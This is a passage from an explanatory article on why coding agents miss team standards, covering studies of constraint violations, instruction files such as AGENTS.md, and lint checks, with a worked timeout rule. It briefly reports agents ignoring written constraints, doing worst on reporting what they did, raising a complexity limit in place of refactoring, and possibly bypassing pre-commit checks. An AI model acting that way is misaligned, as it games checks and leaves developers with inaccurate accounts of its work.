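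Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that every mistake reveals an unwritten requirement. In nearly 5,900 episodes, the developer had apparently already told the agent what to do. If a third of those episodes were mislabeled, the rest would still make up about a quarter of all episodes. In one case, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. The developer had already asked for a small change, so writing that requirement down would not have helped.

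Lopopolo's experience may have been different, because his team enforced many of its written rules with automatic checks. These would have caught many violations before an engineer saw them, so a larger share of the mistakes engineers did see would have involved requirements nobody had written down.

The 15.36% includes some episodes that involved a gap in a single request and no team standard, so it doesn't estimate how often unwritten team standards cause mistakes. For example, one developer asked, "could we paginate?", and the agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, when the developer apparently wanted a way to move from page to page.

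On the other hand, the study probably missed many unwritten standards. Tang and colleagues considered only developers' instructions and intentions. They excluded preferences because chat logs don't provide enough evidence of them, but a team's unwritten standards may be preferences. They also couldn't see corrections made outside the chat, such as when a developer added the missing timeout by hand or a colleague rejected the change in code review the next day. The second pass discarded about 1,200 possible episodes because they depended on facts about the project that weren't in the quoted evidence, and some of those facts may have been unwritten standards. Public repositories also underrepresent companies' internal projects, where teams are more likely to have standards of their own.

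The labels also depend on when a developer states a standard. Suppose a developer objects to a missing timeout, and the agent omits another one ten minutes later. The second mistake would count as a failure to follow a clear instruction, although the standard was unwritten until the first objection.

If the labels are correct, we can say only that missing requirements explain between 15% and 64% of the visible episodes. The upper figure assumes that they explain every episode in which the agent didn't disobey a clear instruction. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became less frequent per developer message, but a growing share of them involved violations of explicit constraints, so the balance of causes may be changing.

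### Design constraints that no test checks

Chat logs are a poor source for standards that developers don't mention. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* avoided this problem by starting with standards that reviewers had raised in the past. Its benchmark, SWE-Shield, links 495 issues to 1,787 of DesignHunter's design constraints. The agents received the issues but not the constraints. Three language models then voted on whether each patch satisfied a constraint, violated it or fell outside its scope. The results were as follows, with the first four rows covering SWE-bench Pro, which has larger and harder tasks than the benchmark behind the other three:

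| Agent and model | Met all applicable constraints | Violated at least one | No constraint applied | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 39.9% | 18.6% | 13.4% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | 40.7% | 43.1% | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 41.1% | 39.1% | 19.8% | 30.4% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 42.7% |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
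| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% | 73.8% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% | 77.0% |

(The published table has GPT-5's first two figures the other way round, but they agree with its other columns only in this order.)

The agents met every applicable constraint in 33–50% of their patches, and all but one did so in fewer than half. These percentages include patches to which no constraint applied, which slightly understates the agents' performance. Without those patches, the range is 43–57%.

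Whether a patch passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it met the constraints. With SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 met all applicable constraints in 53% of the patches that passed and 48% of those that failed. The association, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was at most 0.12 for any agent, and none of the seven results was statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper says it left out cases in which a constraint didn't apply, but I can reproduce its figures only by counting those patches as non-compliant. The association among the other patches could therefore be somewhat stronger or weaker.

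The models' verdicts on constraints are uncertain. In a sample of 318 patches, they agreed with human experts 80.8% of the time. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.79, but kappa can't be much above 0.7 when agreement on three possible verdicts is 80.8%, so the percentage is the safer figure.

On the SWE-bench Pro issues, the four models between them violated 377 different constraints, and all four violated 35 of these. These shared violations may reflect project knowledge that models don't pick up in training. In one Django example, a function that locks files should have caught only the error raised when another process already holds the lock. The agent's patch caught a much broader class, which could hide real failures. But a violation could still have any of the causes in the first table, since a constraint from an old review thread may also appear in a contributor guide or in neighbouring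 code.

### What happens when agents receive the constraints

The same paper tested whether missing information caused the violations by giving agents the constraints for each issue and telling them to revise their patches. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches that violated a constraint fell from 37.15% to 30.80%, a reduction of about one-sixth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 39.92% to 35.27%.

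The improvement suggests the agents lacked some of the information they needed. But if that had been the whole problem, most of the violations should have disappeared. In one case, the agent recognised that it should reuse a project's existing functions for finding the smallest and largest values. Yet the code it wrote didn't make those functions the first choice, and sometimes fell back on the agent's own version.

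We can't infer from the experiment what share of the original violations a written constraint would have prevented. The agents revised finished patches, and an agent that starts with the constraints might choose a different design. The researchers compared the revised patches with the originals, not with patches that agents had revised without guidance, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The revisions may also have introduced new violations, which the net change doesn't show separately. Most of the models passed fewer tests after revising, either because they had to meet the constraints or because any edit to working code can break it.

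The written rule in the experiment by Zhu, Xu and colleagues had a much larger effect, but it named a single implementation. SWE-Shield's constraints often describe several options and the conditions that suit each, so an agent has to judge which one applies. A missing written rule probably explains more mistakes when following the rule would take little judgement.

The SWE-Shield experiments used models from 2025, but newer models also break constraints they are given. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave agents 358 tasks with a total of 2,836 constraints, all stated in the developer's instructions. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.8, met 70.1% of the constraints, and met all of a task's constraints in 19.0% of tasks. Many constraints concerned how the agent worked, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. Across the 14 main combinations of model and harness, agents did worst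 on constraints about reporting what they had done, meeting 41.0% of them. They met 65.7% of the constraints on code style and 63.9% of those on implementation, which are closer to the standards a reviewer would apply to the code.

Adding the constraints barely affected whether agents completed the tasks. The completion rate rose by 0.7 percentage points on average across those 14 combinations, whereas the share of tests passed fell by 27 points in the study of structural constraints. About three quarters of *ANCHOR*'s constraints concerned tools, workflow, the extent of changes, testing or reporting, which may interfere less with writing a correct program. Agents could also complete a task by ignoring a constraint that made it harder.

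Zhu, Lei and colleagues had a model sort 20,726 of the failures by apparent cause. In 38.2%, the agent seemed not to have noticed the constraint, in 21.9% it prioritized something else, and in 14.5% it complied only partly. The model attributed 6.9% to interference from the harness, such as truncated text, and only 5.2% to the limits of the agent's ability. It inferred these labels from the constraints and the judges' reasoning, and the researchers warn against treating them as established causes.

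The harness probably matters more than 6.9% suggests, because it can also affect whether an agent notices a constraint. GPT-5.4-Mini satisfied 58.5% of all checklist items in the OpenCode harness and 30.8% in Cline, with the same tasks and written constraints. If a rerun test produces seven violations without a rule and six with it, the team should try the rule in a different harness before concluding that the model can't follow it.

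## Writing standards as instructions that agents read

When a team finds that an agent lacked a requirement, someone has to write it where agents will read it. This is usually an instruction file, a text file in the repository with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories that have one.

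Most of these files have little to say about several of the qualities that senior engineers enforce in review. For *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, a model extracted 14,902 instructions from 621 files, or about 24 per file. Only 8,726 of them were explicit and asked for a concrete action. Of those, 3,738 concerned implementation details and 1,231 concerned testing, but only 118 concerned security and 37 performance. (Each instruction had a single label, so some rules about reliability may count as implementation details.)

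### How an instruction file reaches the agent

The harness copies the file's text into the context window, usually at the start of a session. Which files it copies depends on the product. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a version of Claude Code that loaded a CLAUDE.md from the repository's top folder but ignored AGENTS.md unless CLAUDE.md imported it. It loaded a CLAUDE.md from a subfolder only when the agent worked on files there. If a team keeps its rules in AGENTS.md and then changes tools, the new tool could load none of them and show no error message.

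An instruction file shares the context window with other text. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) lists six places from which a coding agent gets instructions: the harness's built-in text, a system prompt from whoever set up the agent, descriptions of tools, descriptions of skills, project files such as AGENTS.md, and the user's request. A skill is a packaged set of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for it. The agent also reads code and test output, which soon take up more room than all the instructions together. The developers' files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested averaged 641 words, well under 1% of a window of 256,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. An ordinary instruction file fits easily, but the model may still give more weight to other text in the window.

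As a long session fills the context window, many harnesses have a model summarise the earlier conversation, then continue from the summary. Gloaguen and colleagues set one agent, Qwen Code, to do this when it had used 60% of its window, or about 154,000 tokens. A summary can keep the gist of a rule but lose its details. "Every request needs a ten-second timeout, except in the order listener" might become "the user wants reliable network code", from which nobody could recover the ten seconds or the exception. Similarly, Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that if a system overwrites an agent's stored memory with a shorter version, it can no longer restore what it removed.

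A rule in a repository file is safer than one typed into the chat because the agent can reread the file. But the agent has to recognise that it should, so the rule is safer still if the harness reloads the file after each summary.

### OpenAI's map of about 100 lines

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI began with one large AGENTS.md, and he gives four reasons why it failed. The file crowded out the task, the code and the relevant documents, so the agent missed important constraints or pursued the wrong ones. With so many rules marked as important, the agent fell back on copying nearby patterns. Old rules piled up, and the agent couldn't tell which were still true. Finally, one block of text was hard to check automatically, for example to see whether every part had an owner.

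The team replaced it with an AGENTS.md of about 100 lines that mostly points to other documents:

| Location | Contents |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | The map, which the harness loads in every session |
| ARCHITECTURE.md | An overview of the business areas and the layers of code |
| docs/design-docs/ | Design decisions, with an index, their verification status and the team's core beliefs |
| docs/exec-plans/ | Current and completed plans, with logs of decisions, and a list of known technical debt |
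| docs/product-specs/ | What the product's features should do |
| docs/generated/ and docs/references/ | The structure of the database, and reference material on outside tools |
| RELIABILITY.md, SECURITY.md, FRONTEND.md and others in docs/ | Guidance by subject |
| docs/QUALITY_SCORE.md | A grade for each business area and layer |

Lopopolo calls this progressive disclosure: the agent starts from a short, stable text and learns where to look next. An agent changing the colour of a button, for example, doesn't have to read about timeouts.

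The arrangement works only if the agent opens the right document. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents without a reminder opened a project's policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. A map should therefore tell the agent when to read each document, as in these lines for the online shop:

```markdown
- Before adding or changing a call to another server, read docs/RELIABILITY.md.
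- Before changing how the shop calculates or shows a price, read docs/PRICES.md.
- Page-drawing code makes no network calls. Fetch the data first and pass it in.
```

The last line states the rule itself because an agent about to put a network call in the page-drawing code would otherwise have no sign that a rule exists.

Lopopolo doesn't report comparing the two layouts, and there is little experimental evidence that a longer file weakens each rule in it. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with a file that told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. The agent complied in 60.0% of functions when the file had 25 lines, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. Neither the file's length nor the rule's position in it (top, middle or bottom) made a statistically significant difference. Gloaguen and colleagues also found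 no link between a file's length and the agents' success.

McMillan's longest file was probably much shorter than the one OpenAI abandoned, so the results don't contradict Lopopolo. But they suggest that a team needn't worry much about whether its file has 100 lines or 300. Better reasons to keep the file short are that somebody has to maintain it and that agents spend time acting on whatever it contains.

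### Rewriting a vague standard

The documents the map points to still have to be usable. Garg recommends small, single-purpose instructions for tasks such as writing new code, refactoring or checking security. Each instruction has four parts. A role sets the level of expertise, such as a senior engineer adding a service in line with the team's architecture. Context requirements list what the agent needs before it starts. Categorized standards group the rules by priority: "must follow", "should follow" and "nice to have" for new code. An output format specifies what the agent should deliver, so developers can compare results across runs.

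Suppose the online shop's style guide says "Network code should be robust." An agent could comply by retrying a failed payment three times and charging the customer twice. Here is the same standard in Garg's format, with two of the shop's other rules to fill the lower categories:

```markdown
# Adding or changing a call to another server

Role: senior engineer on the shop's web application.

Read first: docs/RELIABILITY.md and the code that will use the result.

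Must follow
- Set a timeout of at most 10 seconds on every request.
  Scope: all production code, but not tests or one-off scripts.
  Reason: if the other server stops responding, the customer's page
  must not wait forever.
  Right: requests.get(url, timeout=10)
  Wrong: requests.get(url)
  Exception: the order listener, which keeps a connection open for hours.

Should follow
- Begin the names of functions that fetch data with "fetch", not "get".

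Nice to have
- Don't write a shared helper until three places need it.

When finished, list each request you added or changed, its timeout,
and any exception you relied on.
```

An engineer can now tell which programs the rule forbids. The reason also applies to a database query that could hang. The exception names one program, so the agent can't easily apply it to others. The reviewer can check the final list against the code.

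Examples need care because models sometimes treat them as the rule. For *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, a model wrote scripts to check whether agents had followed particular instructions. The researchers inspected 94 of the scripts they had accepted, and 27 didn't implement the instruction correctly. The most common error was to treat an example in the instruction file, such as a particular file name, as a literal requirement. The shop's instruction therefore gives the rule in words, "at most 10 seconds", with the code only as an illustration.

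Garg doesn't report testing the format. The role is probably the easiest part to drop, since the other three contain everything specific to the team.

### Experiments on whether the files help

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model on two sets of Python tasks. They took 300 tasks from well-known projects without instruction files of their own, and 138 from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written one. The agents attempted every task without a file and with one that a model had generated from the repository. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' file. The share of those 138 tasks in which the agent's code passed all the tests was as follows:

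| Model | No file | Model-generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated ones lowered it by about two. On the other 300 tasks, generated files lowered it by half a point. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the difference between the developers' files and the generated ones was. The current version of the study supports only the conclusion that instruction files don't generally improve success. McMillan's May 2026 summary of the study made the stronger claim that they tend to reduce it.

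The files did raise costs. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% in the larger set and 23% in the smaller one, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. Agents with a file ran more tests and read more of the repository. They also followed the file's instructions. When the file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

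Descriptions of the repository's structure were less useful. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a study that found architecture sections in 72.6% of 328 Claude Code files, but in the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code any sooner. Once the researchers had deleted the projects' other documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average, so most of their content probably repeated that documentation.

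Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also tested whether it matters how the agent gets the information. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects and Codex attempted 17, three times under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The project's whole AGENTS.md, always in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
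| Documents by topic, which the agent could open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Again, the differences weren't statistically significant, but the study was too small to settle the question. Khatri estimates that an experiment of this size would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. For two of the projects, the documents by topic also contained at least ten times as much text as AGENTS.md, so the last two rows differ in content as well as delivery.

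Khatri examined the attempts that narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge. In one task, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's version waited for a failure and then tried again. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice. The agent could equally have missed an unwritten requirement of the kind a senior engineer would add to the project's AGENTS.md. The existing file didn't help, but Khatri didn't test a version that asked for early renewal.

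One project's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it and 1.67 times with the documents by topic. Its average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. Khatri noticed this only afterwards, in a handful of tasks, but a specific warning is meant to have this kind of effect. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files were associated with 28.6% shorter running times. Whether a file saves or costs money evidently depends on its contents.

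In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) compared five categories of instruction: an overview, descriptions of functions, implementation details, testing, and steps for rebuilding the library. They used five small Python libraries. For each library and each of the 31 possible combinations of categories, an agent wrote an instruction file based on the original library. An agent then rebuilt the library from that file alone. Doing this with two models produced 310 libraries.

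None of the libraries written by the smaller model, Gemma 4, passed all the original tests, and only 13% of those by GPT-5.4 did. Files with more categories weren't reliably better. Of the 80 GPT-5.4 libraries whose files included rebuilding steps, 13 passed every test, the most for any category. The fewest, 5 of 80, passed when the files included implementation details, the category closest to a team's standards. This is weak evidence against writing such details down, because the researchers made only one attempt per file and rebuilding a tiny library from a description is unlike most programming work.

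### What the tests leave out

All three studies measure success mainly by whether the code passes tests, but a team's instructions often concern qualities that tests don't measure. If the online shop's file leads an agent to add a timeout, the exchange-rate function will pass the same tests as before, so an experiment of this kind would record the extra work but no benefit. Polandra and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't capture security, performance or reliability. Gloaguen and colleagues leave security and efficiency to later research, and they still recommend instruction files for specific conventions and non-functional requirements.

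These experiments give a team good reason not to expect more working programs from an instruction file, but they provide very little evidence about whether the file will make agents meet the team's standards. To find that out, researchers have to check whether agents follow the rules, as McMillan did. The agent put the `// @tracked` comment in none of 524 functions without an instruction file and in about two thirds with one, a difference that ordinary tests would not have detected.

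### How often agents follow written rules

Two-thirds compliance is still poor for a rule that takes one line to obey. McMillan found that compliance depended much more on the task than on the layout of the file. It ranged from 84.4% when the agent wrote a button to 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Within a session, the odds that a function complied fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote, although much of the decline came within the first three or four.

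Compliance rates can also overstate a file's effect, because an agent may do what a rule requires without having read it. Huang and colleagues tried to separate this kind of compliance from compliance caused by the rules. They gave 12 models 60 programming tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread over the places where agents receive instructions. They also identified rules that went against the models' habits, in part by running tasks without the rule to see what the models did. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of all applicable rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that went against their habits. Every model did worse on these rules, by 5.8 points on average.

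The direction of that result is more reliable than the percentages. A language model contributed to 87% of the verdicts, and when the researchers tried a different judge on 116 of them, the two judges agreed on only 62%. The study also gives little reason to reword requirements as prohibitions, since agents broke 23.8% of the rules that required an action or set a minimum and 20.8% of those that forbade something or set a maximum.

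The rules that go against agents' habits matter most to a team, because those rules change the code. Agents improved only modestly when given SWE-Shield's design constraints, which suggests that rules requiring judgement are even harder for them to follow.

Each extra rule also makes an agent less likely to follow all of them, as happens with unwritten requirements. Zhu, Lei and colleagues gave agents about eight constraints per task in *ANCHOR*, and even the best performer met all of them in fewer than a fifth of tasks.

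With other models in the OpenCode harness, agents met every requirement in 11.2% of the tasks with the fewest constraints and links between them, and in 4.2% of the tasks with the most. They met individual constraints about equally often whether these came in linked groups of two or five. The additional constraints seem to have given agents more chances to fail without making them much less likely to meet each one. This reading is tentative because the researchers didn't vary the number of constraints separately from the difficulty of the tasks.

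### When instructions conflict

McMillan also tested a direct contradiction. CLAUDE.md required the `// @tracked` comment inside every function, while AGENTS.md prohibited such comments there. The agent added the comment in 64.1% of functions, compared with 63.7% when there was no contradiction. Compliance with CLAUDE.md therefore barely changed, but every added comment broke the rule in AGENTS.md. If a different engineer had written that rule, she would have seen the agent ignore it in nearly two thirds of functions.

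When instructions conflict, which one an agent follows depends partly on where each is written. Huang and colleagues put contradictory rules in different places, then swapped them, in 916 runs with nine older models. Rules in system prompts, project files and user requests tied for first place, followed by tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. Only six of the nine models showed this exact order, and the experiment used just four pairs of rules. Still, it suggests that a skill is a bad place for an exception to a standing rule. If the order listener doesn't need a timeout, the team should say so next to the timeout rule.

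Agents don't reliably follow the more important of two conflicting requirements, even when the instructions say which takes precedence. In *ANCHOR*, they upheld the higher-priority requirement 64.0% of the time on average. They satisfied pairs of compatible requirements 58.1% of the time. They did worst when they had to do things in a certain order, succeeding in 46.7% of cases. The model that judged these results agreed with human reviewers less often about order and priority than about simpler rules, so some of the apparent failures may be judging errors.

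### What to put in the file

A rule belongs in the standing file if it applies to most tasks and agents tend to break it unless told. A few rules that rarely apply also belong there, because the agent wouldn't think to look them up and breaking them would do serious harm. The shop's agents seldom touch prices, but one line forbidding guessed exchange rates at checkout could keep the shop from selling another batch of headphones for 80 yen each. The remaining lines can hold the map and any warning that saves time on nearly every task, such as how long the tests take.

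Details that matter for one kind of work should load only when the agent does that work. If the work happens in one folder, the team can put an instruction file there, provided its harness reads such files. If the work follows a set procedure, such as releasing a new version, a skill is better because it can include scripts. Other details can go in a document, with a line in the map about when to read it. In each case, the team should check a few session logs to make sure the text reaches the agent.

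The rest is better left out of the file. General advice such as "write robust code" is too vague to rule anything out, and a description of the folders repeats what the agent can already see, although it may help in a repository with no other documentation. A standard that the senior engineers still disagree on should wait until somebody has settled it. A rule that software can enforce needs at most a short mention. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents tend to obey the file even when the code contradicts it, so out-of-date rules should be removed as soon as anyone notices them.

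Rules that the agent already follows unprompted are harder to decide about. The team can find these by removing a rule and running several tasks that it applies to. If nothing changes, the team can leave the rule out of the file, but should keep it in its own records and repeat the test when switching models.

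## Turning standards into automatic checks

McMillan's agent left the `// @tracked` comment out of about a third of the functions it wrote, although its instruction file required one in each. A short program could have found every omission and listed the line numbers, and the agent could then have added the missing comments. Such programs, called linters, check source code without running it and report code that breaks their rules.

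Teams often write such rules in an instruction file instead. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) confirmed 58 cases of files containing rules that a linter normally enforces. One project's file required two-space indentation and lines of at most 80 characters.

### Which standards a program can decide

In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Birgitta Böckeler of Thoughtworks classifies a team's controls over its agents in two ways. Guides steer the agent before it acts, while sensors examine what it has done and give it feedback. Either can be computational (run by an ordinary program) or inferential (run by a language model).

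| | Computational | Inferential |
|---|---|---|
| Guide (before) | A tool that rewrites old code in a new form | AGENTS.md, skills |
| Sensor (after) | Tests, type checkers, lint rules | A reviewer agent |

A team that uses sensors without guides will see the agent make and then repair the same mistakes in every task. Guides still need sensors alongside them, because otherwise the team won't find out whether the guides worked. Computational sensors run in milliseconds to seconds and give reliable results, so the agent can run them after every change.

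An automatic check can determine whether code meets a standard only if the answer depends on something it can read or measure. *Checkstyle+* (2025) notes that a linter can verify that a class name begins with a capital letter, but not that a variable's name is meaningful. Most of the online shop's standards can be checked automatically. A linter can find function names that begin with "get" and network calls in page-drawing code. A test can supply an exchange rate that is 11 minutes old and confirm that the checkout refuses it. But no linter or test can determine whether an abstraction is worth its complexity, so that standard needs a reviewer, either human or model.

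Böckeler finds that computational sensors reliably catch duplicate code, missing test coverage, style violations and departures from the planned architecture. Neither kind of sensor reliably catches an agent that has misunderstood its instructions or built something nobody needed.

### A timeout and retry rule from start to finish

Lopopolo wanted every network call in his team's code to have a timeout and a retry policy. In the talk that Tessl transcribed, he said that no ready-made lint rule checks for this, but that agents make it easy to write one. The online shop could have an agent write such a rule for its Python code.

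Its informal standard is "Every network call must have a timeout and a retry policy." This doesn't settle whether an hour is an acceptable timeout, or whether "never retry" counts as a policy. The team has to answer both questions before anyone can write a check:

> In production code, every request to another server goes through the shop's own function `net.call`. Each call specifies a timeout of 0.1 to 10 seconds and 0 to 2 retries.

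Zero has to count as a policy because payments must not be retried. The shop needs its own function because `requests.get`, which it has used so far, has no setting for retries that a linter could look for. The rule itself is short:

```python
import ast

def is_number(value, low, high):
    return (isinstance(value, ast.Constant)
            and type(value.value) in (int, float)
            and low <= value.value <= high)

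def bad_lines(source):
    text, found = source.splitlines(), set()
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if not isinstance(node, ast.Call):
            continue
        name = ast.unparse(node.func)
        options = {k.arg: k.value for k in node.keywords}
        direct = name.startswith("requests.")
        incomplete = name == "net.call" and not (
            is_number(options.get("timeout"), 0.1, 10)
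            and is_number(options.get("retries"), 0, 2))
        excused = "# network-exception: " in text[node.lineno - 1]
        if (direct or incomplete) and not excused:
            found.add(node.lineno)
    return sorted(found)
```

The rule uses Python's `ast` module to turn source code into a tree, then checks every function call in it. It reports any direct call to `requests`, and any call to `net.call` that lacks an acceptable timeout or number of retries. The team runs the rule on every production file except the one that defines `net.call`.

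| Code | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `net.call("GET", RATES_URL, timeout=5, retries=2)` | Passes | It states both values |
| `net.call("POST", PAYMENT_URL, timeout=10, retries=0)` | Passes | Zero retries is a policy |
| `net.call("GET", RATES_URL, timeout=5)` | Fails | It has no retry policy |
| `net.call("GET", RATES_URL, timeout=None, retries=2)` | Fails | `None` sets no time limit |
| `requests.get(RATES_URL, timeout=5)` | Fails | It bypasses `net.call` |
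| `net.call("GET", RATES_URL, timeout=LIMIT, retries=2)` | Fails, perhaps wrongly | The rule can't tell what number `LIMIT` stands for |
| `from requests import get`, then `get(RATES_URL)` | Passes, wrongly | The name no longer begins with `requests.` |

The false alarm about `LIMIT` is minor because the agent can write the number out. The missed call is more serious, so the team should also forbid other files from importing `requests`. The examples in the table can serve as tests of the rule. Lopopolo recommends testing such rules exhaustively and having agents convert all the existing code at once. For the shop, that would mean adding a timeout to the 95 calls that lack one.

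The order listener still needs its exception:

```python
feed = requests.get(ORDERS_URL, stream=True)  # network-exception: orders may be hours apart; a monitor restarts a dead listener
```

The comment gives a reason that a reviewer can judge, and it exempts only one line. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that repairs linters' warnings or suppresses them, also preferably one line at a time. A comment that covers a whole class can hide warnings about code added later.

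### Error messages written for agents

Most linters would report the missing timeout in a few words. Lopopolo's team writes messages that also tell the agent how to repair the code. The shop's might read:

```text
prices.py:14: network call without an approved timeout and retry policy.
Fix: net.call(method, url, timeout=SECONDS, retries=COUNT)
- timeout: a number from 0.1 to 10, written out in the call.
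- retries: 1 or 2 if repeating the request is harmless, such as reading
  an exchange rate. Use 0 for payments and orders.
Why: a server that stops responding must not stall the customer's page.
If the connection has to stay open, ask an engineer for an exception.
More: docs/RELIABILITY.md
```

The fix comes near the top because, as Lopopolo warns, agents often cut off long output from their tools. The advice about payments covers something the rule doesn't check.

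An accidental omission in one of Böckeler's experiments suggests that the wording of a check's messages matters. For *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), she had agents rebuild an internal web application under a set of automatic checks. Her messages let the agent raise a limit slightly if refactoring seemed unnecessary. It often did so for cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a function, although it could suggest good refactorings when she pressed it. She later found that this was the only limit she had written no guidance for, so the agent had no instruction to treat raising it as a last resort. This is one person's observation of one application, but better messages take so little effort to write that a team can act on it anyway.

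### OpenAI's other checks

Lopopolo has described several other checks and limits in his article and talks:

| Check | What it requires | The quality it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency directions | Code in each business area may depend on other layers in only one direction along a fixed sequence: types, configuration, repository, service, runtime, user interface | Maintainability: engineers can tell which code a change might affect |
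| Validation at boundaries | Code checks the shape of outside data as soon as it arrives | Reliability: bad data fails early, in a known place |
| No untyped values | TypeScript's `any` and `unknown` types may appear only where code parses input from a request or the database | Correctness: the agent can't build on guesses about the data |
| File length | At most 350 lines | Maintainability: an agent can read a whole file cheaply |
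| Snapshot tests | Every interface component has tests that compare its output with a saved copy and exercise every branch of its code | Small, self-contained components, and warning of unintended changes |
| Startup time | Under 800 milliseconds | Speed |

Validation and the ban on untyped values work together. If the exchange-rate server sends a rate as text, or sends nothing, the shop's code should detect the problem when the reply arrives. Every later function then receives a positive number. Lopopolo requires the validation but leaves the method to the agent.

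The dependency rules are structural tests, which examine how the code is organised. Other structural tests look for duplicate data definitions and second versions of shared helpers. Lopopolo added these because agents tended to make one package internally consistent and ignore the shared code elsewhere. The team also split the repository into 750 packages, partly to control which code each one exposes to the rest.

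Böckeler used similar rules to keep the code that calls outside services from depending on the layer above it. The agent broke her dependency rules a few times and corrected itself each time. It also created folders that none of the rules covered, so she added a rule that every new file must belong to a known layer.

Lopopolo presents the 800-millisecond limit only as an example of a request that agents can act on once they can query the application's logs and measurements. His team did keep builds to a standing limit of one minute. According to Latent Space, a slower build didn't fail, but the team stopped other work until it had brought the time back down.

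A check that enforces a startup time limit has to allow for variation between measurements. Suppose the limit is 800 milliseconds and the application's startup times are normally distributed, with a mean of 780 and a standard deviation of 20. If the check measures startup once, it will fail about 16% of changes that don't slow startup. Using the median of nine measurements reduces that to less than 1%.

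### When to apply a check

Lopopolo holds back some constraints until the agent has started work. For a new screen, he lets it prototype until the interface works. Lint rules and tests then require it to break the code into small components that hold as little state as possible. This keeps the initial instructions short, and the agent sees each error message when it can act on it.

Lopopolo is equally slow to turn a standard into a check. He may first discard a bad result and change the prompt. If the problem seems likely to recur, he writes the standard down, then has a reviewer agent apply it, and finally makes it a lint rule or test. At the London conference, a listener asked whether a lint rule would work better for agents than review comments. Lopopolo answered that agents mostly find the relevant documents on their own. He moves a standard to an earlier check when reviewers keep raising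 the same point, or when a task runs so long (his example filled 15 context windows) that the harness's summaries have lost the guidance.

Böckeler wants lightweight checks to run as early as possible, preferably before the agent commits anything. Lopopolo's lint rules also run while the agent is working, so the two differ mainly on how soon a standard warrants a check.

Neither has published a comparison, but how much work it takes to fix a violation late is a reasonable guide. Splitting up a finished component is routine for an agent. But if it has built a page around network calls that the page-drawing code isn't allowed to make, it has to redesign the page, so it should know that rule from the start. Passwords in the code need an earlier check than most violations, because deleting one in a later commit doesn't remove it from the repository's history. *GenAI-based development platform*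 (2026) describes a script that looks for them before every commit. A workflow on the server repeats the main checks in case the agent bypasses the script.

A team also has to decide which checks can block a merge. Lopopolo's team keeps these to a minimum because it finds that waiting does more harm than correcting mistakes later. But a person there tests the desktop application before each release. A shop whose merged code starts charging customers within minutes needs more blocking checks.

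### Passing a check without meeting its purpose

A check usually tests a proxy, something easier to observe than the quality the team wants. For example, code can pass the shop's timeout rule and still stall the customer's page. In the `requests` library, a timeout limits the wait for the next piece of data, not the whole response. If `net.call` only passes its timeout on to `requests`, a server that sends one byte every nine seconds can stall the page indefinitely. The rule will also accept a payment with two retries.

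The remedy is to test whether the code achieves the standard's purpose, at least where failure would do serious damage. One test can run the price page against a fake server that sends its reply a byte at a time, and fail if the page takes more than a few seconds. Another can use a fake payment server that accepts the charge and then drops the connection, and count how many times the server receives the same payment.

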